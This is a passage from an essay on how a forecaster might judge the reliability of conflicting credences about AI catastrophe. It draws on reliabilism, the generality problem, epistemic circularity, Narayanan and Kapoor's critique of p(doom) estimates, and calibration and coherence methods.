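A process can miss p in two ways. Its credences may scatter from one occasion to the next, which is noise, or they may lean in the same direction every time, which is bias. Suppose a forecaster works through the argument for P(D given T) afresh on five occasions and gets 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.071. Suppose also that the evidence really supports 0.10. The average squared error is then

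bias² + noise² = 0.15² + 0.071² = 0.0225 + 0.0050 = 0.0275

The forecaster can see only the scatter, which accounts for less than a fifth of the total. Averaging the five answers would remove most of the scatter but none of the bias.

Dunn's blue jay process is an extreme case because it produces 0.6 every time and so has no noise. Repeating it would never reveal that 0.6 is far too low. Someone would have to check which trees contained blue jays, and nobody can make a similar check for an AI catastrophe. Even noise is hard to detect if the forecaster remembers the previous answer and stays close to it. Asking other people helps only if they don't share the bias, and people who learned an argument from the same few texts may well share it.

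Consistency is therefore a poor basis for ranking the forecaster's three processes. Trend extrapolation has almost no noise, since two people who fit the same curve to the same data get the same date. If the trend changes, both will be wrong by the same amount. Overall judgment probably varies more from week to week, so it looks worse than extrapolation even if its average is closer to the truth.

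The difference also affects the weighted correction. A forecaster who knows the size of a bias can subtract it first. An unknown bias has to go into the error variance, so anyone who sets that variance from the scatter of repeated answers will make it too small. If the same unknown bias affects both P(D given T) and P(D), it contributes to the correlation between their errors.

### Thin evidence and unreliable processes

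People who call a credence unreliable often mean that little evidence supports it, not that an unreliable process produced it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a statement from the weight of the evidence behind it, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

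Imagine a bag of coins with every degree of bias, from always tails to always heads, all equally common. Someone draws a coin and gives heads a credence of 0.5 on the first toss. They know nothing about this particular coin, so the credence has very little weight. But if they did the same with a thousand coins from the bag, about 500 would land heads, so the process is well calibrated.

A second coin from the same bag has already landed heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses, so the credence in heads is again 0.5. If each coin is then tossed once more and lands heads, the credence in heads on the next toss should be 0.67 for the first coin and 0.5005 for the second. The formula for coins from such a bag is (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2).

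Low weight is thus a reason to expect a credence to change, but not a reason to change it now. If the first coin had landed tails, the credence would have fallen to 0.33. Since the two results were equally likely, the average of the possible new credences was still 0.5. When a credence is biased in a known direction, it can be corrected immediately. A birdwatcher who learns that 95% of blue patches are blue jays should raise a credence of 0.6 to 0.95 without looking at the tree again.

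When credences conflict, one credence's low weight can justify revising it if the others draw on evidence that it leaves out. Suppose the owner of the first coin had a credence of 0.5 in heads before tossing it, and then found a record of 100 earlier tosses, 70 of them heads. The credence should rise to about 0.70. The only flaw in the process that produced the 0.5 was that it didn't include the record.

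P(D given T) has little weight, since it concerns AI that nobody has yet observed. Thin evidence is no more a reason to lower the 0.25 than to raise it. To justify lowering it, the forecaster would need to show that such arguments tend to give figures that are too high, or point to evidence that the argument omits. A person can also read hundreds of papers on AI risk and then settle on a p(doom) by wishful thinking. The least-reliable-process rule should count against that credence, because the process behind it is unreliable even though plenty of evidence was available.

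### The generality problem

To rank processes, a forecaster must first decide how to describe them. Goldman noticed that one can describe the same process broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability depends partly on the description. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, consider this problem fatal to process reliabilism. In their main example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. Three descriptions of how Smith formed this belief are all correct. Smith used sight, which is fairly reliable. Smith also recognised a maple from its appearance, which is more reliable, and identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, though this obstruction was a pane of glass.

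Each of the forecaster's credences has equally varied descriptions:

| Credence | A description that suggests high reliability | A description that suggests low reliability |
|---|---|---|
| P(T) = 0.80 | Extending a benchmark trend by one year, many times over | Dating human-level AI from a trend |
| P(D given T) = 0.25 | Drawing a conclusion from stated premises | Predicting the behaviour of an unprecedented technology from general premises |
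| P(D) = 0.05 | Weighing up everything one knows | Writing down a gut feeling |

A forecaster can rank any of the three processes last by choosing from the right-hand column for its credence and the left-hand column for the other two. Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, worries that reliabilists similarly decide by intuition whether a belief is justified, then pick a description with a matching degree of reliability and offer it as the explanation. A forecaster who dislikes the idea of a 20% risk could do this without noticing.

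Using the narrowest possible description doesn't help because, as Goldman pointed out, it may fit only one case, which gives the process a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Conee and Feldman ask for a general principle that selects one description, gives sensible verdicts, and doesn't assume the answer by using a phrase such as "belief based on adequate evidence". To use the least-reliable-process rule, the forecaster must also be able to apply this principle before ranking any processes.

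The simplest way to classify belief-forming processes is by everyday categories, but Conee and Feldman reply that these are too broad. A hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. "Trend extrapolation" is too broad in the same way, since it covers forecasts of both next year's benchmark score and the arrival of human-level AI.

Mark Heller proposes that the context of a conversation settles which description matters. Conee and Feldman accept that this sometimes happens. If a driver says an old car can be started in three ways (rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key) and then calls the method just used reliable, everyone knows which method the driver means. The forecaster has similarly listed three processes by name, but unlike the driver's methods, they are too broad to have a stable success rate.

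William Alston looked to psychology instead. On his view, each belief comes from one particular mental function, which responds to some features of a situation and ignores others, and that function defines the process. Conee and Feldman answer that many functions operate at once. A pot of water boiling at sea level is an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and physicists recognise all three. Similarly, a forecaster who extends a curve is using a habit of extending this curve, a habit of extending technology curves, and a habit of expecting the future to resemble the past.

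Lyons offers a more precise version, in which the process is the exact step-by-step procedure the mind carried out, together with the values of any psychological variables that affect how it runs, such as attention or mood. This fixes the description in advance and leaves the choice of categories largely to psychologists. However, it seems to class the two kinds of extrapolation as one process, because a forecaster who has fitted a curve can read off the value for next year or for 2040 in the same way and in the same state of mind. The difference in reliability comes from the world, which has more time to depart from the curve by 2040, and Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate problem. The proposal is also hard to apply to conceptual argument, because nobody can yet write down the procedure by which a person gets from premises about training to a figure of 0.25.

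Pettigrew adapts a solution by Juan Comesaña, who defines a process by the evidence a belief is based on. The process behind P(D given T) would be "forming a credence of 0.25 in this statement on the basis of this argument". This description is definite enough for the forecaster to write down before ranking anything. But the reliability of the process depends on how often the catastrophe would follow in possible situations where the forecaster has the same argument and the AI exists. Estimating that frequency is the same task as estimating P(D given T), so the definition gives no independent way to rank the process.

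Tang avoids this by counting similar statements as well. If Ida hears from her biology teacher that Darwin was born in 1809, whether her credence of 0.9 is justified depends on how often the teacher is right about Darwin in general. For an AI catastrophe, someone would have to decide which other conclusions are similar enough to count, and the generality problem returns. Tang relies on Alston's psychological functions to settle such cases but doesn't claim a full solution.

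People may agree well enough in practice on how to describe the process behind a belief. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that whether they do is partly an empirical question, that work in cognitive psychology gives some grounds for optimism, and that philosophers need experiments to settle it. Agreement about how Smith identified a tree would not guarantee agreement about AI forecasts, for which people have had far less time to develop shared categories. It can also be unclear where a process begins. Weatherson, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that even a single belief results from many overlapping processes. For example, when someone writes down a p(doom) in ten seconds, the process behind it may have taken those ten seconds or ten years of reading.

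None of these replies gives the forecaster a description that is fixed in advance, suitably narrow and possible to check against outcomes. The forecaster can still write down a description of each process before considering its reliability, then see whether the ranking holds under other reasonable descriptions. If conceptual argument comes last under all of them, it doesn't matter which the forecaster uses. The choice is harder when the ranking changes, because the available evidence gives little help in making it. Many past forecasts with known outcomes fit the description "forecasting from an argument", but most of them were about matters very unlike AI. There are no known outcomes for the narrower description "forecasting an AI catastrophe from an argument".

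## Why ranking processes without a track record tends to run in a circle

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of other events can't make up for the lack of outcomes for AI catastrophe, mainly because such a catastrophe has no close reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate its probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and the choice of data might change the estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher whom they quote, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

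People have proposed estimating the risk of AI catastrophe from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it. A forecaster's past success doesn't help either. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe them because of that record.

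Long horizons are another obstacle. Nobody can score the forecaster's P(D) until the end of 2040 unless the catastrophe happens sooner. If the forecast is of extinction and proves correct, there will be no survivors to score it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that overestimating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better average Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, each would need about a hundred million.

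So many questions are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's average advantage is about 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ N) due to luck. This shrinks to about 0.00003, roughly the size of the advantage, only when N reaches a hundred million.

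They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such an error from the data. Someone could look only at the questions that the cautious forecaster rated at 1%. About 0.5% of those events happen, so roughly a thousand such questions, out of 100,000 in all, would begin to expose the error. If the events were really one-in-a-million risks, about 300 questions would be enough, because 300 events with a true probability of 1% would all fail to happen only about one time in twenty.

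The forecaster has to choose between 5% and 20%, which is easier still. With forty comparable, independent questions, the chance that three or fewer of the events will happen is 86% if the true rate is 5%, and 3% if it is 20%. The obstacle is finding forty comparable questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mainly on the missing reference class.

Supporters of such forecasts can reply that many important risks lack a clear reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge whether a conflict might lead to their use. Forecasts of nearer events can also help show whose view of AI is right. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day is 1% likely, and the second thinks it is 80% likely. If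 the attack happens, it is evidence for the second person's view by a factor of 80 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think success in forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results, is evidence of future success in forecasting milestones. But the cyberattack would mostly be evidence about what AI can do and how people misuse it. Two people could agree about both and still disagree about whether AI that outperforms experts would escape human control, and much of the dispute over P(D given T) is about that question.

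A missing track record, like thin evidence, is not a reason to prefer the lower risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay objects that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about what increases it.

### Judging a process by the credence in dispute

Without outcomes, the forecaster has to rank the processes by reasoning about them, and can easily assume the conclusion while doing so. In the simplest case, the forecaster says that the argument behind P(D given T) must be bad because 25% is absurd.

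Inferences of this form are sometimes sound. If a thermometer shows 60°C in an ordinary living room, we know it is broken because we can feel that the room isn't that hot. The forecaster has no such separate evidence. The 25% looks absurd only next to the 6.25% that follows from P(T) = 0.80 and P(D) = 0.05, and P(D) is one of the credences in dispute. Someone who found the argument convincing could equally say that overall judgment must be a bad process because 5% is absurd.

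The weighted correction can also become circular. With illustrative errors of 0.1 for P(T), 1.0 for P(D given T) and 0.5 for P(D), it put the risk at 6.6%. Suppose the forecaster notices that the argument's figure is four times too high by the standard of the other two, and therefore raises its error from 1.0 to 1.386, the size of the gap. The risk falls to 5.9%. A forecaster who trusted the argument could instead use the same gap as evidence against P(D) and raise that figure's error to 1.386, and the risk would rise to 12.4%.

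The statistician Simon French raised a related problem with a model by Lindley and colleagues, in which an investigator rates how well someone else judges probabilities. French suggested that this rating might depend on the investigator's own view of the event, for example if the two people had usually agreed in the past. Lindley and colleagues answered that their model partly allows for this, and that information known to both people might explain the rest. When a forecaster rates their own processes, the investigator and the subject are the same person and share all their information. So it is unsurprising if the forecaster gives the highest rating to the process whose answer they already believed, and that rating is not evidence that the process is reliable.

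### Testing a process with its own results

A process can also seem reliable because someone has used it to check itself. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) uses sense perception as an example. Suppose you believe, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. If I check by looking too, I also rely on sense perception. If I set up a camera, someone still has to look at the photographs. Suppose I collect many such checks and conclude that perception is reliable. I had to trust perception to accept my premises, which Alston calls epistemic circularity. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

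The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of the problem. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she notes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge has been right every time. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The gauge is in fact reliable, but Roxanne's procedure would have given it a perfect record even if it had been stuck. Titelbaum calls this "no-lose epistemology" in the subtitle of the paper *Tell Me You Love Me*.

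A forecaster can do the same with AI. Suppose the forecaster has answered ten questions about future AI twice, once by overall judgment and once by working through an argument, and the two answers differ every time. To find out which process is better, the forecaster judges which answer to each question seems right, all things considered. The overall-judgment answer is marked right all ten times, because the forecaster used overall judgment to do the marking. Marking the answers by working through more arguments could give the opposite result.

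Self-tests can provide some evidence of reliability. Stewart Cohen considers someone who tests their colour vision by looking at things. If the colours kept changing, that would count against the person's vision, so steady colours are slight evidence in its favour. But if red things always looked green, the test would not detect the problem. A self-test, like repeated answers to the same question, can reveal noise but not a steady bias.

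Steup argues in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* that we can reasonably judge a witness by the witness's own testimony, as long as there is plenty of it and we assess it critically. A long statement has many places where contradictions could appear. Conceptual arguments about AI can be checked in a similar way, because the same premises about training usually have many consequences. If the premises imply both that an AI system would hide its goals and that it would pursue them openly from the start, the forecaster has a reason to distrust them. If the premises are consistent, they have passed a fairly weak test.

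Alston defends circular arguments more strongly than this. He holds that a person can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that perception is reliable. If so, the premises of the circular argument are justified, and they can justify its conclusion. But he accepts that the argument cannot rationally convince someone who really doubts perception, because they would doubt the premises too. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that the same defence is available for crystal-ball gazing. If the ball is reliable, its own record can show that it is, but this does not help anyone decide whether to use one.

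### The ranking comes from a process too

Even if the forecaster avoids both mistakes and ranks conceptual argument last, that ranking is also a judgment, and the process that produced it may be unreliable. It may even be one of the three under review. For example, the forecaster might base the ranking on an essay that reasons from general premises about human psychology to the conclusion that people go wrong when they reason from general premises. The forecaster would then be relying on a conceptual argument to rank conceptual argument last, and the more convincing the essay is, the less the forecaster should trust reasoning of its kind.

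Savage met a version of this regress when he considered attaching probabilities to probabilities. The method that Lindley and colleagues built in response requires the investigator to judge the size of each error. If those judgments conflict, someone has to reconcile them before using them, which takes further judgments. Lindley and colleagues concede that this could go on forever, and they stop it by assuming that the investigator is coherent. They think this assumption is reasonable because fallible people can often find and repair their own inconsistencies when they reflect.

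That assumption does not guarantee a good ranking. Errors of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5 for P(T), P(D given T) and P(D) are coherent, and so are errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The first set leads to a risk of 6.6% and the second to 15%. But Lindley and colleagues mention that, with their approach, an investigator who has settled the error sizes can use them for a whole set of problems. A forecaster who settles them before looking at P(D) has less opportunity to adjust them to reach a favoured answer.

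Alston shows that the regress affects every belief. If we demand a reason for a belief, then a reason for trusting the source of that reason, and so on, we soon return to a source we have already used, because people have only a few kinds, such as perception, memory and reasoning. Alston concludes that no belief can meet this demand, but not that all beliefs are unjustified. He thinks we can support any particular belief as securely as we like, but can't also support everything we used to support it.

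Even a ranking of weather forecasters depends on trusting a rain gauge. The ranking works because people who disagree about tomorrow's weather still accept yesterday's gauge reading. To rank the processes behind the AI risk credences, the forecaster also needs grounds that are not in dispute.

### Asking for an independent assessment

The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga hold that when two people disagree, each should assess the other's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. In a standard example of Christensen's, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first friend shouldn't conclude that the second made a mistake merely because the answer isn't $43. But the first could point out that the second has had more to drink, or has usually been wrong when they checked such sums with a calculator.

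The same rule can apply to one person's conflicting credences. The forecaster would set aside the argument for 0.25 and the considerations behind 0.05, then use the remaining evidence to judge which process is more trustworthy.

It isn't clear how much the forecaster has to set aside. The friends need to set aside only one sum, but disputes about AI risk involve many other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up to a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, which found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. These might include how quickly societies adapt to new technology, or how much to trust abstract reasoning. A forecaster who sets aside only the AI argument may still let an unexamined distrust of abstract reasoning decide the ranking, but setting aside everything connected to the dispute may leave no basis for ranking the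 processes.

It is also unclear what to do when the remaining evidence points neither way. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova considers someone who realises that they would not be so liberal if they hadn't grown up in a liberal household, and asks whether this should make them less confident. She accepts that we must revise a belief when we have good independent reason to think it mistaken, but not that we must revise it whenever we lack good independent reason to think its source reliable.

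The second demand leads to general scepticism. Applied to sense perception, it requires evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on the senses, and Alston's examples suggest that there is none. If we support one source with another, the demand applies to the second source as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this difficulty to the ancient Greek sceptics, who argued that we need reliable methods to identify true beliefs, and need true beliefs to identify reliable methods. Anyone who accepted the demand would have to give up nearly everything they believe, and it would be odd to apply it only to AI.

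Requiring independent proof of reliability would also be useless for ranking. Overall judgment and conceptual argument both lack such proof on AI catastrophe, and trend extrapolation lacks it on the arrival of AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. A forecaster who required it would have to reject all three credences, and would be no closer to knowing which was worst. The lack of proof that conceptual arguments about AI are reliable is therefore not a reason to rank them below overall judgment.

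The first demand also has a gap, because the contradiction is good independent reason to think that at least one of the three credences is mistaken but doesn't show which one. Each can look reasonable on its own, so a forecaster who waited for specific evidence against one of them might never revise any.

The conflict limits how the forecaster may defend each process. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann distinguishes malignant from benign epistemic circularity by whether the person already doubts the source they are relying on. Someone who has never doubted their colour vision may perhaps use it to conclude that it is reliable. But someone who seriously doubts it can't remove the doubt by looking at more colours, because the doubt applies to whatever they see. The forecaster is in the second position because they have found the contradiction, so they can't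 use their overall judgment to restore their trust in it.

Bergmann's distinction doesn't cover every case. Nobody doubts Roxanne's gauge, yet she still seems to learn nothing about its reliability. Some philosophers answer that people are entitled to trust their basic sources without evidence. Alston later argued that it is practical to keep using ways of forming beliefs that are deeply rooted in our lives and very hard to abandon. Whatever its merits for sight and memory, this defence is weak for a p(doom), because people could easily stop producing such numbers.

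### What thermometers had that AI forecasts lack

Scientists have escaped a similar circle before. To show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, one must already be able to measure temperature, which requires a thermometer. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang has described how people developed good thermometers without a correct one to compare them with.

The makers of early thermometers began with touch. They could tell hot from cold by touch well enough to show that liquid in a glass tube rises with heat, and could then use the tubes to correct touch. If you put one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, while the liquid in the tube settles at a single level. Freezing and boiling water provided points stable enough to build a numerical scale.

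In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, even though they matched at the fixed points. Air thermometers matched much better, even when Regnault varied the density of the air. He therefore preferred air, without knowing the true temperature in any test. Thermometers that give different readings in the same bath can't all be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the air thermometers might have shared an error, but it gave later scientists a better starting point.

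Like a disagreement between thermometers, the conflict between the forecaster's credences proves that something is wrong. But Regnault could return to the same bath, change the thermometer's glass or gas, and see what difference it made. Lindley and colleagues point out that nobody can take independent repeated readings of one person's belief, because people remember their earlier answers. The forecaster also has no fixed points to calibrate against, because nobody knows the right answer for any case close to an AI catastrophe.

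Other people's estimates provide more evidence, but it is hard to tell which process produced each one. In the 2022 tournament, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. The median superforecaster estimate was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. Thermometers that disagreed this much would fail Regnault's test. But Regnault knew what each of his thermometers contained, whereas a participant's estimate may combine overall judgment, conceptual argument and deference to colleagues in unknown proportions. The spread shows that at least some of these estimates are badly wrong, but not which process caused the errors.

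### A test for the grounds of a ranking

The forecaster can still keep the dispute out of the ranking by using only reasons that someone with the opposite view of the disputed credence could accept without first changing that view. In the running example, a reason for ranking conceptual argument last should be acceptable to someone who believes the 0.25 figure, and a reason for ranking overall judgment last should be acceptable to someone who believes the 0.05 figure.

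| Ground for ranking conceptual argument last | Could someone who believes the 0.25 accept it? |
|---|---|
| A 25% chance of catastrophe is absurd. | No. It denies the credence in dispute. |
| Whenever overall judgment and argument differed about AI, overall judgment seemed right. | No, if overall judgment decided which was right. |
| Nobody has proved that such arguments are reliable. | Yes, but it applies equally to overall judgment. |
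| Equally informed people who work through the argument get very different figures. | Yes, if someone has measured this. |
| Similar arguments about earlier technologies usually overestimated the danger. | Yes, if the record bears it out and the cases are similar enough. |

People can accept a ground for ranking the processes and still reject the ranking. Someone who believes the 25% figure might grant that people get very different figures from the argument, but reply that people get even more varied figures from overall judgment. Both sides could then collect data to compare the spread, but they could not do that with a complaint that 25% is absurd.

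A forecaster can apply the test alone by imagining that the same reasoning had produced a different number. For example, the argument about goals and training might have led to 2.5% instead of 25%, with equally speculative premises and as many steps. If the forecaster would then have found the argument sensible, they are objecting to the number rather than the process.

Claims about bias need care, because people readily find bias in those who disagree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can also signal commitment. Someone with a high estimate could accept all of this as a reason for caution, but could also ask what draws other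 people to careers in which a low estimate is convenient. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss the reasons for underestimation, partly because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI development. That may be a fair principle for policy, but someone who believes the 0.25 has no reason to accept it as evidence about which process is closer to the truth.

A drawback of the test is that it can keep a correct insight from affecting the ranking. An expert might correctly sense that 25% is far too high but be unable to give any reason that an opponent could accept. The insight still counts through the expert's own P(D). Letting it affect the ranking as well would count it twice, and would give the same privilege to every forecaster who merely felt as certain.

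A specific mistake in the argument is different because someone who believes the 0.25 can verify it and accept the correction. If the forecaster finds, for example, that a step rests on a false claim about how developers train AI systems, they should rework the argument and replace the 0.25 with the resulting figure. They need to rank the processes only if the new figure still conflicts with the other two.

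## Indirect evidence of reliability when outcomes are missing

Nobody can score the forecaster's three processes on AI catastrophe, but people can measure things that might correlate with accuracy: how much a process's answers change when someone asks again, whether the answers are consistent with each other, how well the process does on related questions with known answers, and how much it disagrees with other processes. They can also consider the kind of task. Each approach needs an assumption that links the evidence to the truth, and for AI that link is often weak.

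### Stability under repetition and rewording

The forecaster's own estimate of the error is the easiest evidence to ask for. An error of 0.5 in the logarithm of P(D), the illustrative figure in the weighted correction, means being 90% sure that the right credence lies between about 0.02 and 0.11. Most people can state a range like that, but they tend to make it too narrow. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) compared physicists' published error ranges with later and better measurements. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the better value lay outside the 98% range 7% of the time, instead of 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

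If the errors were normally distributed, a miss rate of 14% means that the typical error was about 1.6 times what the physicists had claimed, and a rate of 57% means that it was about four times. (A true 98% range extends 2.33 standard deviations on each side. One that misses 14% of the time extends only 1.48.)

If the forecaster understated every error by the same factor, the corrected risk would not change, because the weighted correction depends only on the ratios between the errors. But the physicists' ranges were too narrow by very different amounts in different sets. Suppose the forecaster's errors of 0.1 for P(T) and 1.0 for P(D given T) are right, but the error of 0.5 for P(D) should be 2.0. The corrected risk is then 15% instead of 6.6%.

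Asking the same question again avoids relying on the forecaster's self-knowledge. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, which compares people with AI language models, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) note that people's probabilities for an event vary between occasions even when they have learned nothing new. This scatter is largest for probabilities near 0.5 and smallest near 0 and 1. One model they discuss explains this by assuming that people imagine a few cases and count those in which the event happens. The scatter is then proportional to √(q × (1 − q)), where q is the underlying probability.

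On this model, a credence of 0.05 would scatter half as much in percentage points as a credence of 0.25, so P(D) would look more stable than P(D given T). But measured as a proportion of the credence, the scatter of P(D) would be two and a half times as large, so it would look less stable, even though the same mental process had produced both figures. The proportional comparison suits the forecaster better because the forecaster multiplies the three credences together.

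The model also includes a steady pull towards 0.5, which repeating the question would not reveal. If a person imagines ten cases and the pull is equivalent to adding two more, one with the event and one without, an underlying credence of 1% becomes 9% on average.

Some answers are stable only because people stick to them. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people for the chance that a well-known person would do something within 30 days, for instance that Theresa May would call an election. Participants then estimated the action's chance of success and the minimum chance the person would require before acting, and answered the original question again. If the estimated chance of success is above that minimum, the person will probably act, so the direct answer should be above 50%, and if it is below the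 minimum, the answer should be below 50%. Nearly 64% of participants broke this rule at least once in three questions. Although 30% of them changed their judgments afterwards, only 12.8% of the inconsistent judgments became consistent. A p(doom) that someone has repeated for years may be stable for the same reason.

Changing the format of the question is a stricter test, since the person can't simply repeat a remembered number. The best-known example comes from research connected with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes. In a survey of 912 college graduates who answered in percentages, the median chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by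 lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". Someone who feels the danger is slight would then need to give a lower probability when answering in odds, which fits the direction of the shift. But thinking about lightning and future presidents could lower the answers in any format. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute post suggested separating the two effects by showing some people rare examples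 as percentages and others common examples, such as a die roll, as odds.

A factor of 600,000 is 13.3 in natural logarithms. If the forecaster's overall judgment shifted by anything close to that, the 0.05 would carry almost no information about AI. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected smaller effects among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up surveyed only the public. The forecaster can at least write each credence both ways, since someone who is comfortable with 5% but hesitates at 1 in 20 has not yet settled on a credence.

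Forecasters can also give timelines by naming the years by which the AI's arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, instead of giving the chance that it exists by 2040. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) put forecasting questions to 1,147 people in both forms over several surveys. When people named quantities for fixed probabilities, their accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys correlated at 0.58. When they gave probabilities for fixed ranges, the correlation was only 0.26, so an early score was a much poorer guide to a later one. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since the paper's simulations show that probability scores bunch together when outcomes are unsurprising. A yes-or-no question such as D can't use the better format, in which people name quantities.

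If rewording a question changes the answer by a factor of ten, at least one of the two answers is badly wrong. But a stable answer can still be biased, so consistency tests can discredit a process more easily than they can support one.

### Coherence on related questions

People who contradict themselves less tend to forecast better. In a 2011 paper, Guanchun Wang and colleagues used nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people had given for events in the 2008 US presidential election. Many of the questions were about combinations of events, such as a candidate winning two particular states, so a person's answers could break the laws of probability. The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from the nearest set that obeyed those laws, and gave more weight to people whose answers were closer. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those that gave everyone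 equal weight.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found something similar in two studies published in 2013. They asked extra questions whose answers had to fit logically with the answer of interest, then used those answers to correct each person's probabilities and decide how much weight to give each person. The resulting weighted average was up to 30% more accurate than a simple average. The extra questions also reveal when people say 0.5 to mean they have no idea. For example, someone might give 0.5 to each of three possibilities, only one of which can be true, and those probabilities add up to 1.5 when they can't exceed 1.

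The forecaster could test overall judgment in this way by estimating, on separate days, how likely it is that the first AI catastrophe comes by 2040, between 2041 and 2100, and at any time up to 2100. Suppose the answers are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. The first two should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.07. The nearest coherent set changes each answer by a third of that gap, so its distance from the original set is 0.07 ÷ √3, or about 0.04.

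It would be unfair to compare that distance with the results for the other two processes. The distance is zero for a forecaster who extrapolates a trend, because every date comes from one curve. It is also zero for an argument set out as a chain of steps whose probabilities are multiplied together, even if the inputs are made up. The people in the election study presumably all relied on much the same unaided judgment, so a contradiction suggested carelessness or a poor grasp of probability. A contradiction between unaided answers is much less informative when the alternative is a calculation that can't produce one.

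A forecaster can test their credences for coherence by judging separately how likely AI is to stay under human control and how likely it is to escape, then checking whether the answers add up to 1. Coherent credences can still be wrong, so the test is most useful for comparing two people who use the same process, or for checking an argument before anyone multiplies its probabilities.

### Nearby questions with known answers

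Risk analysts often need expert judgments about events that have never happened, such as the failure of a new kind of reactor. Since the early 1990s, they have used Roger Cooke's method, which mixes the real questions with seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

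With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest value. If an expert has five in each, half the answers lie outside ranges that should have missed only a tenth of them. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries. Cooke gives the most weight to experts who are both well calibrated and informative (their ranges are narrow), and no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff.

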